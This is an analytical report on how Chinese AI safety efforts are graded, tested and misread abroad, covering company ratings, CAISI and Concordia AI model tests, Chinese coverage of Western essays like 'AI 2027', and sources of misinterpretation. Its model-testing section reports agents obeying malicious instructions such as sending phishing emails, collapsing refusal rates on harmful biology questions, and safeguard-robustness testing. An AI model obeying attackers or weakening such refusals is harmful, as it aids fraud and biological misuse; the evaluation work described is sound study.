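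The institute has tried to reduce the bias by giving reviewers a short explanation of Chinese regulation alongside the evidence for each area. One of the seven reviewers, Zeng Yi, works in Beijing. The grades probably include some credit for the rules, since the institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". If Colville is right about what the CAC tests, some of that credit may be for political censorship.

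Publishing the CAC filings would probably help a company's transparency grades more than its risk assessment grades. The filings might show that the company had filtered its training data and tested its model on thousands of questions. But for risk assessment, reviewers look for tests of dangerous abilities such as cyberattacks and autonomous replication, and Colville's account of the standard mentions no such tests.

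The grades for current harms depend less on what companies publish about themselves, because they also draw on standard safety tests of the models, incidents, privacy and military use. On these grades, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only one grade step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta, but Z.ai trails OpenAI by 1.4 points overall. Much of that gap therefore comes from testing programmes, frameworks and governance, the areas where foreigners see least of what Chinese companies do. Answering the survey doesn't seem to have helped Z.ai much, since it finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer.

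The institute also has a point of view and has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. One of the six graded areas is existential safety, or preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. All three Chinese companies failed in this area, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral, and no company scored above a D+. For a reader who cares mainly about fraud or privacy, the grades for separate areas are more useful than the overall score.

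### Model tests from Beijing and Washington

Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, so outsiders can test the models without the developers' help. Beijing-based Concordia AI does this through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The main U.S. government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Remler's report for CNAS also covers model tests but mostly compiles other people's results.

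| | Concordia AI | CAISI | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Tests models | Tests models | Mostly compiles existing tests |
| Coverage | At launch, models from 15 leading developers worldwide | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba models, with American models for comparison | Seven leading Chinese developers |
| Main subjects | Cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, loss of control | Chinese official positions, obedience to malicious instructions, cyber skills | Military, political and economic risks to the United States |

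The summary of the CNAS report lists Baidu as one of the seven developers, but the main text lists ByteDance instead.

Concordia's results describe the whole industry. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which presented the platform at its launch, reported that risk indices had risen sharply over the previous year in all four areas. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

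The August increase is hard to interpret because a new version of the platform launched in July. An index can rise because models have become more capable, their safeguards have weakened or the testers have changed the calculation. The platform also covers American models, so an industry-wide rise doesn't show that Chinese companies in particular have broken their promises.

CAISI's best-known results concern politics. According to Remler, CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations in both Mandarin and English, then measured what percentage of the Communist Party's talking points appeared in the answers.

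| Model | Mandarin | English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, released four months later | 25.7% | 15.9% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. In English, the first DeepSeek-R1 repeated fewer of the party's positions than these American models did, so testing it only in English would have missed the problem. CAISI measured how many talking points appeared, so a score of 25.7% doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers were propaganda.

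Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 25% and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B about 14%. Remler concludes that Chinese models align more closely with party ideology with each new and better version. The two DeepSeek results support this, but one result each from Moonshot and Alibaba isn't enough to show a trend at either company.

China Media Project also found differences between companies in a small 2025 test. It asked three chatbots in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models recommended none and only praised the government's work. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones. The test is too small to rank the companies, but it shows how the political requirements can affect an ordinary request.

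CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so the political positions it found came from the models themselves, not from a filter in a company's app. This is the right test for a foreign business that plans to download a model. It is less informative about a chatbot in China, where the company may add filters for politics or dangerous requests. A model can therefore look both less censored and less safe in CAISI's test than it does to a user in China.

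Evaluators can also differ on what counts as a good result. Remler mentions two tests by Chinese academics, ChineseSafe and ChiSafetyBench, that score models on whether they correctly identify text as "safe" or "unsafe" under Chinese regulations. DeepSeek-R1 scored much higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o. A company could report that result as progress on safety, while CAISI would treat some of the same behaviour as political bias.

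Other tests come closer to what both governments would call safety. CAISI found that DeepSeek agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, such as sending phishing emails. The ratio alone doesn't show how common the behavior was, since the rates could be 1% for American agents and 12% for DeepSeek's, or 8% and 96%. Remler reports that DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful cyber requests less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5.

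The biology results are the most direct check on the December pledge. When three companies moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the refusal rate for harmful biological questions fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's models, from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's and from 34% to less than 1% for MiniMax's. Tencent, MiniMax and a ByteDance subsidiary had all signed the pledge. Remler doesn't say when the drops occurred, so some may have come before the companies signed, but rigorous testing before release should have caught declines this large.

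Refusal rates later recovered. Remler thinks the companies added safeguards only after public tests had exposed the problem. The timing fits his explanation, but developers may have fixed the models during routine development. If he is right, public testing can change what companies do even when a pledge hasn't. Companies would then also have a reason to train models for the published questions, so testers need to keep some questions private.

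Remler overstates when he concludes that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risks, because he reports elsewhere that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refuse harmful biological questions at high rates. This fits Concordia's finding in May that safeguards against misuse were improving, though Concordia covers developers worldwide.

Both sources also find that models are becoming more capable in dangerous areas, but the two sources are not fully independent. Remler's charts of cyber skills use results from Concordia, CAISI and the developers on CyBench, a set of professional-level security exercises. According to Remler, models such as GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking could handle common, straightforward tasks but needed human guidance for complex ones, while GPT-5 could complete some harder tasks alone.

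Part of that gap may come from the testing conditions. Concordia used a standard setup and allowed each model 30 interactions, while Anthropic and xAI tested their own models with their own software and sometimes with fewer exercises. Remler notes that models score higher on the same exercises when they have better supporting software. A fair comparison would give Chinese and American models the same tools and number of attempts.

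The Chinese and American tests differ most in what they leave out. None of Concordia's four areas covers political bias, so someone who read only Concordia could miss what worries Colville. A Beijing organisation would probably find it hard to publish a ranking of how honestly models describe the Tiananmen Square massacre. The CAISI results that Remler reports don't directly measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An agent that obeys an attacker is a serious security problem, but it is different from one that resists its operators. A reader who relied on CAISI alone could conclude that censorship and poor security were the main dangers.

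Political controls may also weaken a model's technical safety. Remler cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that politically sensitive topics in a request made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe security flaws. This is one company's result for one model, but if other testers confirm it, there would be reason to test political content and technical safety together.

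Test results also go out of date quickly. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release. Remler wants it to publish them within 72 hours. Concordia's report on the first quarter of 2026 came out on 29 May. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, and Z.ai has released GLM-5.3, so anyone quoting a score should give the exact model and the date of the test.

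## What Chinese readers see of Western AI safety writing

Chinese readers also follow a foreign debate through summaries, partial translations and a few intermediaries. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examines how mainland media covered four Western essays about advanced AI. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat who reads Chinese, did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. AI Frontiers published it in May 2026.

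### Four essays in 61 Chinese sources

Duff analysed 61 sources, including WeChat accounts, news sites and discussions on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. He doesn't give his search terms or say how he chose the sources, so nobody could repeat the search or estimate what he missed. All four essays predict that AI will far surpass human abilities within a few years.

| Essay | Main argument or subject | Chinese articles | Estimated readership | State-affiliated coverage |
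|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | None |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | A state-backed think tank |
| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A scenario of a US-China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million | The Paper |
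| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | The main risks from powerful AI and how to defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million | The Paper |

Duff thinks the increase in coverage over time suggests growing Chinese interest in transformative AI, perhaps partly because of DeepSeek's success in early 2025. But "Superintelligence Strategy" and "AI 2027" came out about a month apart that spring, and one got six articles while the other got more than 20. An essay's subject seems to matter at least as much as its date. "Situational Awareness" had a second wave of coverage a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had done well, so that coverage is weak evidence of interest in safety.

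The Paper, a state media outlet, ran an article on "AI 2027", but the article came from AI Era, a popular account that had already posted it on WeChat and Sina Finance. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a 2025 forum post, reports this in a review of nine Chinese items, mostly from the first few days after the scenario's release. Republishing a technology account's summary is weak evidence that anyone in government wanted people to read it.

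### What commentators kept and what they cut

Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay. He describes the general pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement". AI Era, for example, called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he strongly supports American controls on chip exports to China and his essay presents the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. But editors publish neutral summaries because they expect people to read them, which doesn't show that the editors or readers found the argument convincing.

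Readers on Zhihu were less polite. In the thread on "AI 2027" that the earlier study examined, some users took the forecast seriously, one of them because Kokotajlo had made accurate predictions before. Others called it "semi-science fiction" or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. Many objected to how it portrayed China.

Professional summaries often avoided that argument by leaving China out. Only 43% of Duff's sources mentioned US-China competition, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% among sources on "AI 2027" and 18% among those on "The Adolescence of Technology". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay that omitted the paragraph singling out the Communist Party. A headhunting firm's translation referred to "large state entities" instead of the party.

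These cuts can also remove part of the safety argument. In "AI 2027", competition pushes the US and China to neglect safety despite warning signs. AI Era's timeline kept the growth in AI abilities but dropped every reference to China, so its readers missed much of the explanation for why nobody stops. On the video site Bilibili, one account posted only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors, leaving out sections on the race with China and on misalignment.

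Self-censorship is the most likely reason for the political cuts. The original essays appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, and some Chinese writers discussed the sensitive passages, which would be surprising if the state had ordered their removal. One blogger called China "East Big", and another recounted the whole plot by presenting it as science fiction. Duff adds that technology readers may find geopolitics less interesting.

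He also infers from the open access and neutral coverage that China had no coherent official narrative about transformative AI. That goes further than the evidence allows. According to the earlier study, Chinese censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people, so they may have left the essays alone because the audience was small.

### What view counts leave out

Duff's readership estimates are rough. Most of his sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. For a little over 20 articles on an essay to total 1 million views, they must average almost 50,000 each, so a few popular pieces probably account for much of the total. The Zhihu threads on Amodei's essay alone had nearly 280,000 views.

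Views also overstate the number of readers, because one enthusiast may open several articles on the same essay, and some people close the page after the headline. If each person opened five articles, 1 million views would represent 200,000 people.

The "AI 2027" thread shows how brief and passive this attention can be. In April 2025, it had 155,480 views but only 238 followers and a little over 36 replies, according to the earlier study. Duff later put the views of threads on the scenario at nearly 200,000. If his figure includes the same thread, more than three quarters of those views came within a month of the scenario's publication. The only full Chinese translation that the earlier study found, attributed to Google's Gemini model, had 105 views.

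Articles aren't independent of each other. Several early ones gave the length of "AI 2027" as 76 pages when it was 71, which suggests that their writers copied from one another. A count of articles can therefore overstate how many people took a separate interest in the original, because several articles may draw on one influential summary.

Deleted posts may cause the opposite error, an undercount, because a researcher who collects articles months later can count only those that survive. The Carnegie Endowment describes how discussion of a clip about people living to 150, which included a remark by Xi, surged on Chinese platforms before officials suppressed it. Nothing suggests that this happened to the four essays.

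Even an exact count of readers wouldn't measure influence. Duff suggests that contributors to outlets such as AI Era may influence officials and AI developers, and he cites Sheehan's research on how academics and journalists bring foreign ideas into Chinese regulation. This is plausible, but he doesn't trace any policy to the four essays. CAICT's request that companies consult OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks is much better evidence of Western influence, and it may have happened because only a few people at CAICT had read them.

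### What scholars and companies follow

Chinese academics also read longer and less dramatic Western work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February. That month, Liu and Yuan (2026) introduced it to readers of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*. They asked whether the world had become safer since the previous edition.

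In July, other scholars at Fudan criticised Bengio's review. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report on superintelligence and ethics, call it one of the two best-known reports on AI risk but object to its method, which they describe as identifying, measuring and then managing risks. They think this works for ordinary AI but would fail for superintelligence, because the danger would lie in changed relationships between people and machines, to which nobody could assign a clear probability. Their example is an American man who became attached to Google's chatbot Gemini and killed himself, and whose father sued Google over his death.

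Yang's team also cites the 2023 pause letter, the 2025 statement against developing superintelligence and Google DeepMind's levels of AGI. Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. Yang's team responds with its own proposal, an "Ethicist AI", which would detect conflicts of values and leave the final decision to humans. But Fudan's English announcement, CGAIG's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026), doesn't mention Bengio or his report, so foreigners who read only that would miss the criticism.

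Technical researchers cite Western safety work too. R²AI, a paper whose last author is Zhou Bowen, refers in its opening paragraph to Guaranteed Safe AI, a Western research programme that aims to give mathematical assurances about what an AI system will do. At the launch of Tsinghua's AI safety hub in July 2026, Labenz saw slides that credited METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, Palisade Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. Speakers named research centres in Berkeley and London as models for the hub.

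Some of the AI safety writing that reaches Chinese readers is joint work by Chinese and Western scientists, so calling it Western is misleading. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports a statement that scientists drew up in London in April. The scientists warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua helped found the series of meetings that produced the statement.

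Senior leaders at a large Chinese technology company told Labenz and other visitors that they had an AI agent survey the American debate on AI safety and give them a daily report, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz doesn't name the company because he kept all his conversations in China anonymous. This is one firm's account of itself to foreign guests, and it is unclear who reads the reports or whether anyone acts on them. A company might also want such reports to follow competitors or prepare for foreign regulation.

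The professor Labenz asked about estimates of catastrophic risk also said he and his colleagues didn't really read "AI 2027", because it was "too political". Duff suggests that organisers of US-China dialogues can assume considerable familiarity with Western ideas about transformative AI, at least among participants who know the technology, but the professor's answer is a reason to check what participants have read.

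### Where Chinese readers may go wrong

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) covers general-purpose AI, which includes today's chatbots. Yang and colleagues probably misread this as artificial general intelligence (AGI). They write that the report classifies the new risks of AGI, and they give as an example of AGI's technical flaws that models make up plausible but false information, which current models already do. The Chinese terms for "general-purpose AI" and "artificial general intelligence" both use 通用 ("general"), which may explain the confusion. A reader of the Fudan report could conclude that Bengio's panel was mostly describing future machines.

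Chinese readers could also mistake the same review for British policy. A Chinese document site lists its copy, *2026年国际人工智能安全报告* (2026), with "UK government" in the title line and as the source. The label is understandable because the British government published the review, but Bengio and colleagues say that the independent experts had full discretion over the content. A reader who relied on the label could cite a scientist's finding as the British government's official position, much as foreigners sometimes treat a Chinese professor's proposal as state policy. The risk is at least as great with "Situational Awareness", because a private author's call for an American Manhattan Project is easy to mistake for a government plan.

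Readers can also mistake a scenario for a firm prediction. "AI 2027" has two endings, and in one of them humans keep some control. The most thorough Chinese blog post in the earlier study omitted that ending, which made disaster seem inevitable. The blogger may not live in mainland China.

Some Chinese readers see safety arguments as a cover for containing China. Labenz heard that some people in China considered AI safety a Western psychological operation to slow the country down, though he met nobody who said so. The Zhihu users who thought "AI 2027" was meant to influence American policy had a milder suspicion. These suspicions have some basis, since Aschenbrenner wants the United States to stay dominant and Amodei supports chip controls. But someone who wants to restrict China can also be worried about AI, and not all safety researchers share these two authors' politics.

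Chinese analysts can also read too much into an institution's name. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu, 2026), another Fudan report, argues that Western countries have moved away from AI safety. It cites the themes of recent summits, the Trump administration's deregulation and the new names of the British and American AI safety institutes. The summits and deregulation support the argument, but the new names are weaker evidence because the American institute, now CAISI, still tests whether models will follow malicious instructions.

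### Does China read the West better?

Labenz contrasts the company's daily reports with the launch of the Tsinghua hub, for which he found no coverage in English-language outlets. Others go further and claim that Chinese readers follow the West far better than Western readers follow China. Some evidence supports this. Four months after CnAISDA launched, Carnegie Endowment researchers published a study of it and noted that little had been publicly reported about it. Chinese researchers also routinely publish in English, while few Western safety researchers can read a Chinese policy document.

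Comparing a Chinese company's best effort with a gap in Western news coverage is unfair, because the West also has specialists who translate Chinese texts, annotate speeches and publish regular digests. The *China x AI Reference List* (2025), for example, is a detailed English guide to the subject, first published in February 2024 and updated in August 2025. On the Chinese side, an older, sceptical forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, described the members of China's online safety forums as mostly expatriates and people outside the country who repeated or translated Western ideas. That may no longer be true, but it is a reason to ask who on the Chinese side is reading Western work.

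Citations would allow a fairer comparison, provided that it took account of how much each side publishes. Suppose that 80 of every 100 safety papers are Western and 20 are Chinese. If researchers paid no attention to nationality, Chinese papers would give 80% of their citations to Western work, and Western papers would give 20% to Chinese work. The raw figures would suggest neglect where there was none. A simple correction is:

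attention ratio = share of citations given to the other side ÷ the other side's share of all papers

| Invented example | Citations given to the other side | Other side's share of papers | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese papers | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
| Western papers | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |

In this example, the Chinese share is eight times the Western share, but only twice as large after correction. A real study would also need a rule for joint papers and a separate analysis of work published only in Chinese.

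News coverage needs a similar test. Researchers could search English-language media for coverage of four prominent Chinese texts on AI risk, and Chinese media for coverage of Duff's four essays, using the same rules and the same length of time after publication. They would need to count each republished article only once and record what each summary left out.

Such a study would probably find that Chinese technology media and researchers pay more attention to Western safety writing than their Western counterparts do to Chinese work. It wouldn't show that they understand it better, especially since so many summaries leave out the politics. To measure understanding, researchers could give the same short quiz to policy advisers and safety researchers in both countries. Chinese participants might have to say who wrote "AI 2027" and whether it is American policy, and Western participants might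 have to say whether TC260's framework binds companies.

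## How misreadings arise and what reduces them

Many mistakes about Chinese thinking on AI safety start with a wrong assumption about who is speaking, why, or whether the evidence is current. Around 2022, fifteen China researchers, twelve at universities and three at think tanks, gave interviews about how foreign research on the country goes wrong. Nearly all worked in Europe. The interviewers found most of them through their own contacts, so the results are the opinions of some experienced people, not a survey of the field. Several of the pitfalls they named also appear in writing about AI safety.

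### Treating China as one actor

Many of the fifteen warned against claims about what "China" does or what "the Chinese" believe. One pointed out that Xi has only 24 hours in a day and that more than 90 million other party members may have something to say.

People who make the "but China" argument mistakenly treat China as a single actor when they assume it will never slow down. For about six months in 2023, Chinese companies had answers to ChatGPT ready, but the government stopped them from launching while officials wrote standards, as Labenz recounts on The Cognitive Revolution. A claim about what "China" wanted in those months would therefore be wrong about either the companies or the government. The delay shows that officials could hold the industry back, but not that they feared losing control of AI.

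People who want to be reassured can make the same mistake by seeing CnAISDA as proof that Beijing has decided to take catastrophic risk seriously. The Carnegie Endowment researchers trace CnAISDA instead to years of positioning by a few well-connected people, including Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Even members of a single Chinese team may disagree. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner, the centre's interim executive director, describes a discussion where some of the Chinese organisers wanted to talk only about superintelligence and others wanted to include broader questions of development.

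An observer can catch this error by identifying the body responsible and checking what others did about the same subject. For example, the AI agent OpenClaw became a craze in China in early 2026, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes several responses. The head of the National Data Administration cited OpenClaw to argue that a good agent should be honest about risks. Cybersecurity firms, which sell protection, published advice on using it safely, and researchers at Tsinghua and the company Ant Group proposed a security framework. These responses all dealt with risk, but for different reasons, while a great many people were just using the agent.

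### Assuming that the other side reasons as you do

Americans debating open-weight models usually focus on what anyone could do with a model, because nobody can recall it after release. From that point of view, a Chinese company that gives away a powerful model looks careless. Labenz came to think that Chinese officials and researchers worry less partly because they believe the state could still contain a model within China. The state could press cloud providers to stop hosting the model, have it removed from download sites, and perhaps find unregistered operators by their electricity use.

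This confidence doesn't help other countries, where no government has such powers and a released model can't be withdrawn. But overlooking the danger abroad is a different mistake from not caring about danger at all. A foreign negotiator might persuade officials who overlook it by explaining how a pathogen released in an attack elsewhere could spread to China.

Labenz has a similar explanation for why Chinese companies never published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. His best guess is that companies and officials see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. People can use explanations like this to excuse almost anything, so it helps to check what else would be true if they were right. If he is right, companies should be willing to help write official standards, and ten signatories of the December 2024 pledge helped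 with the CAC's standards. But his guess doesn't explain why Zhipu signed a promise in Seoul to publish a framework if publishing one would have been improper.

Foreigners can also exaggerate the differences. One of the fifteen complained about students who explain Chinese behaviour by quoting Confucius and offer no data. In China, Labenz repeatedly asked whether anyone was working on a set of Confucian principles for AI, and found nobody. One professor told him that their generation probably knew less about traditional philosophy than any other in Chinese history, since they were all engineers.

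Another interviewee thought that Western students should learn more about their own countries before judging China. This advice also applies to the missing frameworks. The French company Mistral hasn't published one either, so an explanation that relies on something uniquely Chinese is probably incomplete.

### Quoting what suits the argument

On his podcast, Labenz reads out three questions from Xi's July 2026 speech: how people should live with machines that think, how to protect safety when algorithms take part in decisions, and how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics. The Chinese text in People's Daily (2026) has a fourth question, 当鸿沟不断拉大,普惠如何实现 (how can everyone benefit when the divide keeps widening?). Without it, the passage sounds like the opening of a speech about AI safety. The full passage leads more naturally into Xi's first proposal, which encourages open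 source and the use of AI throughout industry.

A listener who heard only the three questions would get a slightly wrong idea of Xi's priorities, though Labenz wasn't hiding anything. His show notes link to a full translation, and he begins the episode by saying that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, which is evidence against his own case.

Selective evidence can also make China look more threatening. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, gives an example in a 2022 proposal written with Pradyumna Prasad. Senior American defence officials cited a figure for Chinese AI spending in speeches, and he says it was probably about 100 times too high. The figure supported an argument for more American spending, which may be one reason nobody checked it sooner.

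Researchers face pressure to be less critical of China and also to be more critical. Some of the fifteen people said that scholars soften their criticism to keep their access to China. One described an editor who wanted a book chapter to be more critical than the evidence justified. Others thought people exaggerated self-censorship, and pointed to how much critical work academic journals publish.

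Readers can guard against misreading a text by looking in it for the passage that someone who disagrees with their interpretation would quote. If the interpretation accounts for both that passage and the one they relied on, it is probably sound. This requires reading the whole document, which takes a few minutes for Xi's speech but could take an afternoon for a CAICT report.

### Keeping an old judgement after the facts have changed

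Many foreigners first learned about Chinese AI regulation when it was mostly about controlling online information. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) agrees that the early rules had this focus, but adds that regulators have since used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content and to restrict companion chatbots, and that safeguards for AI agents are emerging. Describing the system only as censorship is therefore out of date, but it would be just as wrong to say that safety has replaced censorship, because the political requirements remain.

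Schneider and Prasad's proposal is also out of date. They wrote that COVID restrictions made it impossible for Americans to study in mainland China. By the spring of 2026, more than 50,000 young Americans had visited under an exchange initiative that began in November 2023, according to a figure from Xi in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many stayed long enough to learn much Chinese, so the shortage of language skills may remain even though the border has reopened.

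Some judgements go out of date within weeks. Labenz argues that China has no equivalent of America's independent AI safety non-profits and that universities do the work instead. Later in the same episode, he describes the new safety hub at Tsinghua, apparently funded by philanthropy, and says it may complicate his argument.

Observers can guard against this by dating every claim and checking for newer rules, models or institutions before repeating it. Dates also help when two sources seem to contradict each other, because the sources may be describing different years.

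### Missing what nobody reported in English

The launch of the Tsinghua hub in July 2026, for example, was easy for English-language readers to miss. Its five leaders, including a European professor who is taking a post at Tsinghua, want it to join the leading hubs among the roughly 16 AI safety hubs that its founders have counted worldwide. After Labenz found no English coverage, the people who prepared his show notes searched in English and Chinese and found only Tsinghua's Chinese-language announcement.

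A failed search doesn't prove that no report existed, but the event was easy to overlook. Tsinghua University's Chinese news page listed it on 21 July, between an item on robotic touch and one about a summer study tour. The hub's Chinese name is 清智人工智能安全枢纽, and someone searching in English would have to guess whether to translate 安全 as "safety" or "security".

Tsinghua had announced another new AI hub in English that April, a partnership with the United Nations University on ethical and responsible AI development (Tsinghua University, 2026). A Chinese journals site later carried the press release as *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026). Someone who followed Tsinghua only in English would therefore have learned about the ethics hub but not the safety hub. The reason may be that the ethics hub had an international partner with its own publicity staff,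 rather than that Tsinghua wanted to hide the safety work.

Even when an English page exists, it can mislead. Tsinghua University's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) credits a Beijing meeting on AI safety to the "Institute of Wisdom". This is apparently the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose Chinese name includes the character for "wisdom". A search for the academy's usual English name could miss the page.

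Another page, Tsinghua University's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), seems to list Andrew Yao as a professor at Berkeley. In the Chinese account from Tsinghua University (2023), Stuart Russell holds the Berkeley post and Yao is at Tsinghua. Anyone using the English page to count Chinese and American participants could count Yao as American.

For events like the hub launch, the best precaution is to keep a list of institutions' Chinese names and check their Chinese news pages regularly. Machine translation makes this quick, though someone still has to choose the institutions.

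### Relying on a few intermediaries

Much of what foreigners read about Chinese AI safety comes from Concordia AI, which also takes part in the field. It wrote a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Lab. It also hosted a forum at the 2025 World AI Conference and covered the forum in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. Earlier that year, Concordia AI worked at the Paris AI summit, and its newsletter reported the launch of CnAISDA there. Being at the summit probably helped its staff understand the launch, but they also have reason to stay on good terms with the people behind it.

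The China AI Bulletin is a second regular source, but its publisher, the Safe AI Forum, has a similar double role. According to Tsinghua AIR, the forum was one of two hosts of an April 2026 meeting in London between Chinese and Western scientists. The forum needs Chinese scientists to keep coming to such meetings.

Foreign analysts have funders and audiences as well. CSET started with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supports work on catastrophic AI risks. Schneider thinks this freed its staff from the constant fundraising that distracts other think tanks. He says funders of foreign policy research in Washington also include defence contractors and the governments of Japan and Taiwan. A journalism fellowship has paid the salary of a reporter at his newsletter, ChinaTalk.

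These interests are a reason to look for someone with different interests who has reached the same result, though they don't make anyone's findings wrong. One useful comparison is on model safety, where Concordia's monitoring platform compares 47 models and Adam Gleave of the American research organisation FAR.AI has tested how hard it is to get around models' safeguards. According to The Cognitive Revolution, both found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the strongest, followed by Google's and xAI's, and then Chinese models.

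The agreement is more convincing because the result is awkward for Concordia, whose chief executive argues that China takes safety seriously. But the agreement supports only the general ranking, not Concordia's exact scores or its finding that risks have risen severalfold.

Concordia's count of safety papers has much weaker outside support, since Labenz took his figure from the same database. To check the count, another team would need to apply the same selection criteria to a sample of papers and see whether it chose the same ones. Concordia's reports on regulations are easier to check, because anyone who reads Chinese can compare them with the published regulations.

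### What each remedy adds and costs

No single remedy deals with all these errors. A full translation helps readers spot selective quotation, but it can't inform them of an event that nobody wrote about. A visitor may hear about the event but still misunderstand a document.

| Remedy | What it adds | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full translation | Readers can check a quotation in context | Takes skilled work and doesn't show which phrases matter |
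| Annotated text | Connects a phrase to earlier documents | Relies on one specialist, who may be working quickly |
| Forum of several experts | Puts disagreements side by side | Often draws on the same few people |
| Visit | Reveals unpublished work and opinions | Good access takes months, and others can't easily check the results |
| Unofficial dialogue | Shows how well each side understands a risk | Private, with selected participants |
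| Public repository | Keeps documents searchable after they disappear | Needs money to build and maintain, and holds only published texts |

Most of the other ways to reduce misreadings depend on full translation. CSET had translated more than 100 Chinese policy documents by 2022. But the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang told Congress that collecting and translating documents is tedious rather than hard, and that the hardest part is knowing enough to interpret them. Machine translation has therefore reduced the work in the easier part. Most of the fifteen researchers considered Chinese language skills important, though they disagreed about how good a researcher's Chinese needs to be. One used machine translation to decide which documents were worth reading, but still needed Chinese to notice its errors.

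Annotations supply some of the knowledge that readers lack. Sheehan published his translation of Xi's speech, with 29 footnotes, on the day Xi gave it. Because he worked so quickly, he made the slip over "equal emphasis", which a second specialist might have caught.

A forum of experts makes it easier to see where they disagree. For example, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives four assessments of China's AI industry, three of them by people who had attended the conference. Paul Triolo also helped translate the 2017 AI plan and contributed to DigiChina's collection on the April 2025 Politburo session. His experience is valuable, but he is one source, even when readers come across him in all three places.

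Visits are most useful for finding things to follow up. Labenz's two weeks in China led him to the Tsinghua hub and to unpublished research on confining dangerous abilities within a model. He paid his own way and accepted only about six meals, which limited his hosts' influence. But he kept his conversations anonymous, so others can't check them, and he couldn't follow one panel because the live interpretation was so poor. Serious fieldwork takes much longer. One of the fifteen spent a year in China and needed the first six months to get access to the right people.

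Experts from the two countries also meet in unofficial "Track II" dialogues. Tsinghua University reports that it has held 14 rounds with the Brookings Institution on AI and international security since October 2019. The separate International Dialogues on AI Safety had held five meetings by April 2026, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

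Sheehan argues that such talks can be useful without trust. Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who claim to take a risk very seriously, but by asking detailed questions they can often tell whether those officials have thought about it and worked on safeguards. Good answers are evidence that the officials understand the risk, but don't commit them to act on it. Explaining how to test for an ability could also help the other side build it. Sheehan would probably accept an exchange that made an adversary's model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

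Lingua Sinica's *china chatbot 26* is more suspicious of international agreement on safety. It argues that the Chinese government emphasises common ground and plays down differences abroad, while insisting on its own methods at home. Both views could be right, since a Chinese scientist's concern may be both sincere and useful to the government. To avoid being misled, participants can compare what they hear with Chinese rules and research.

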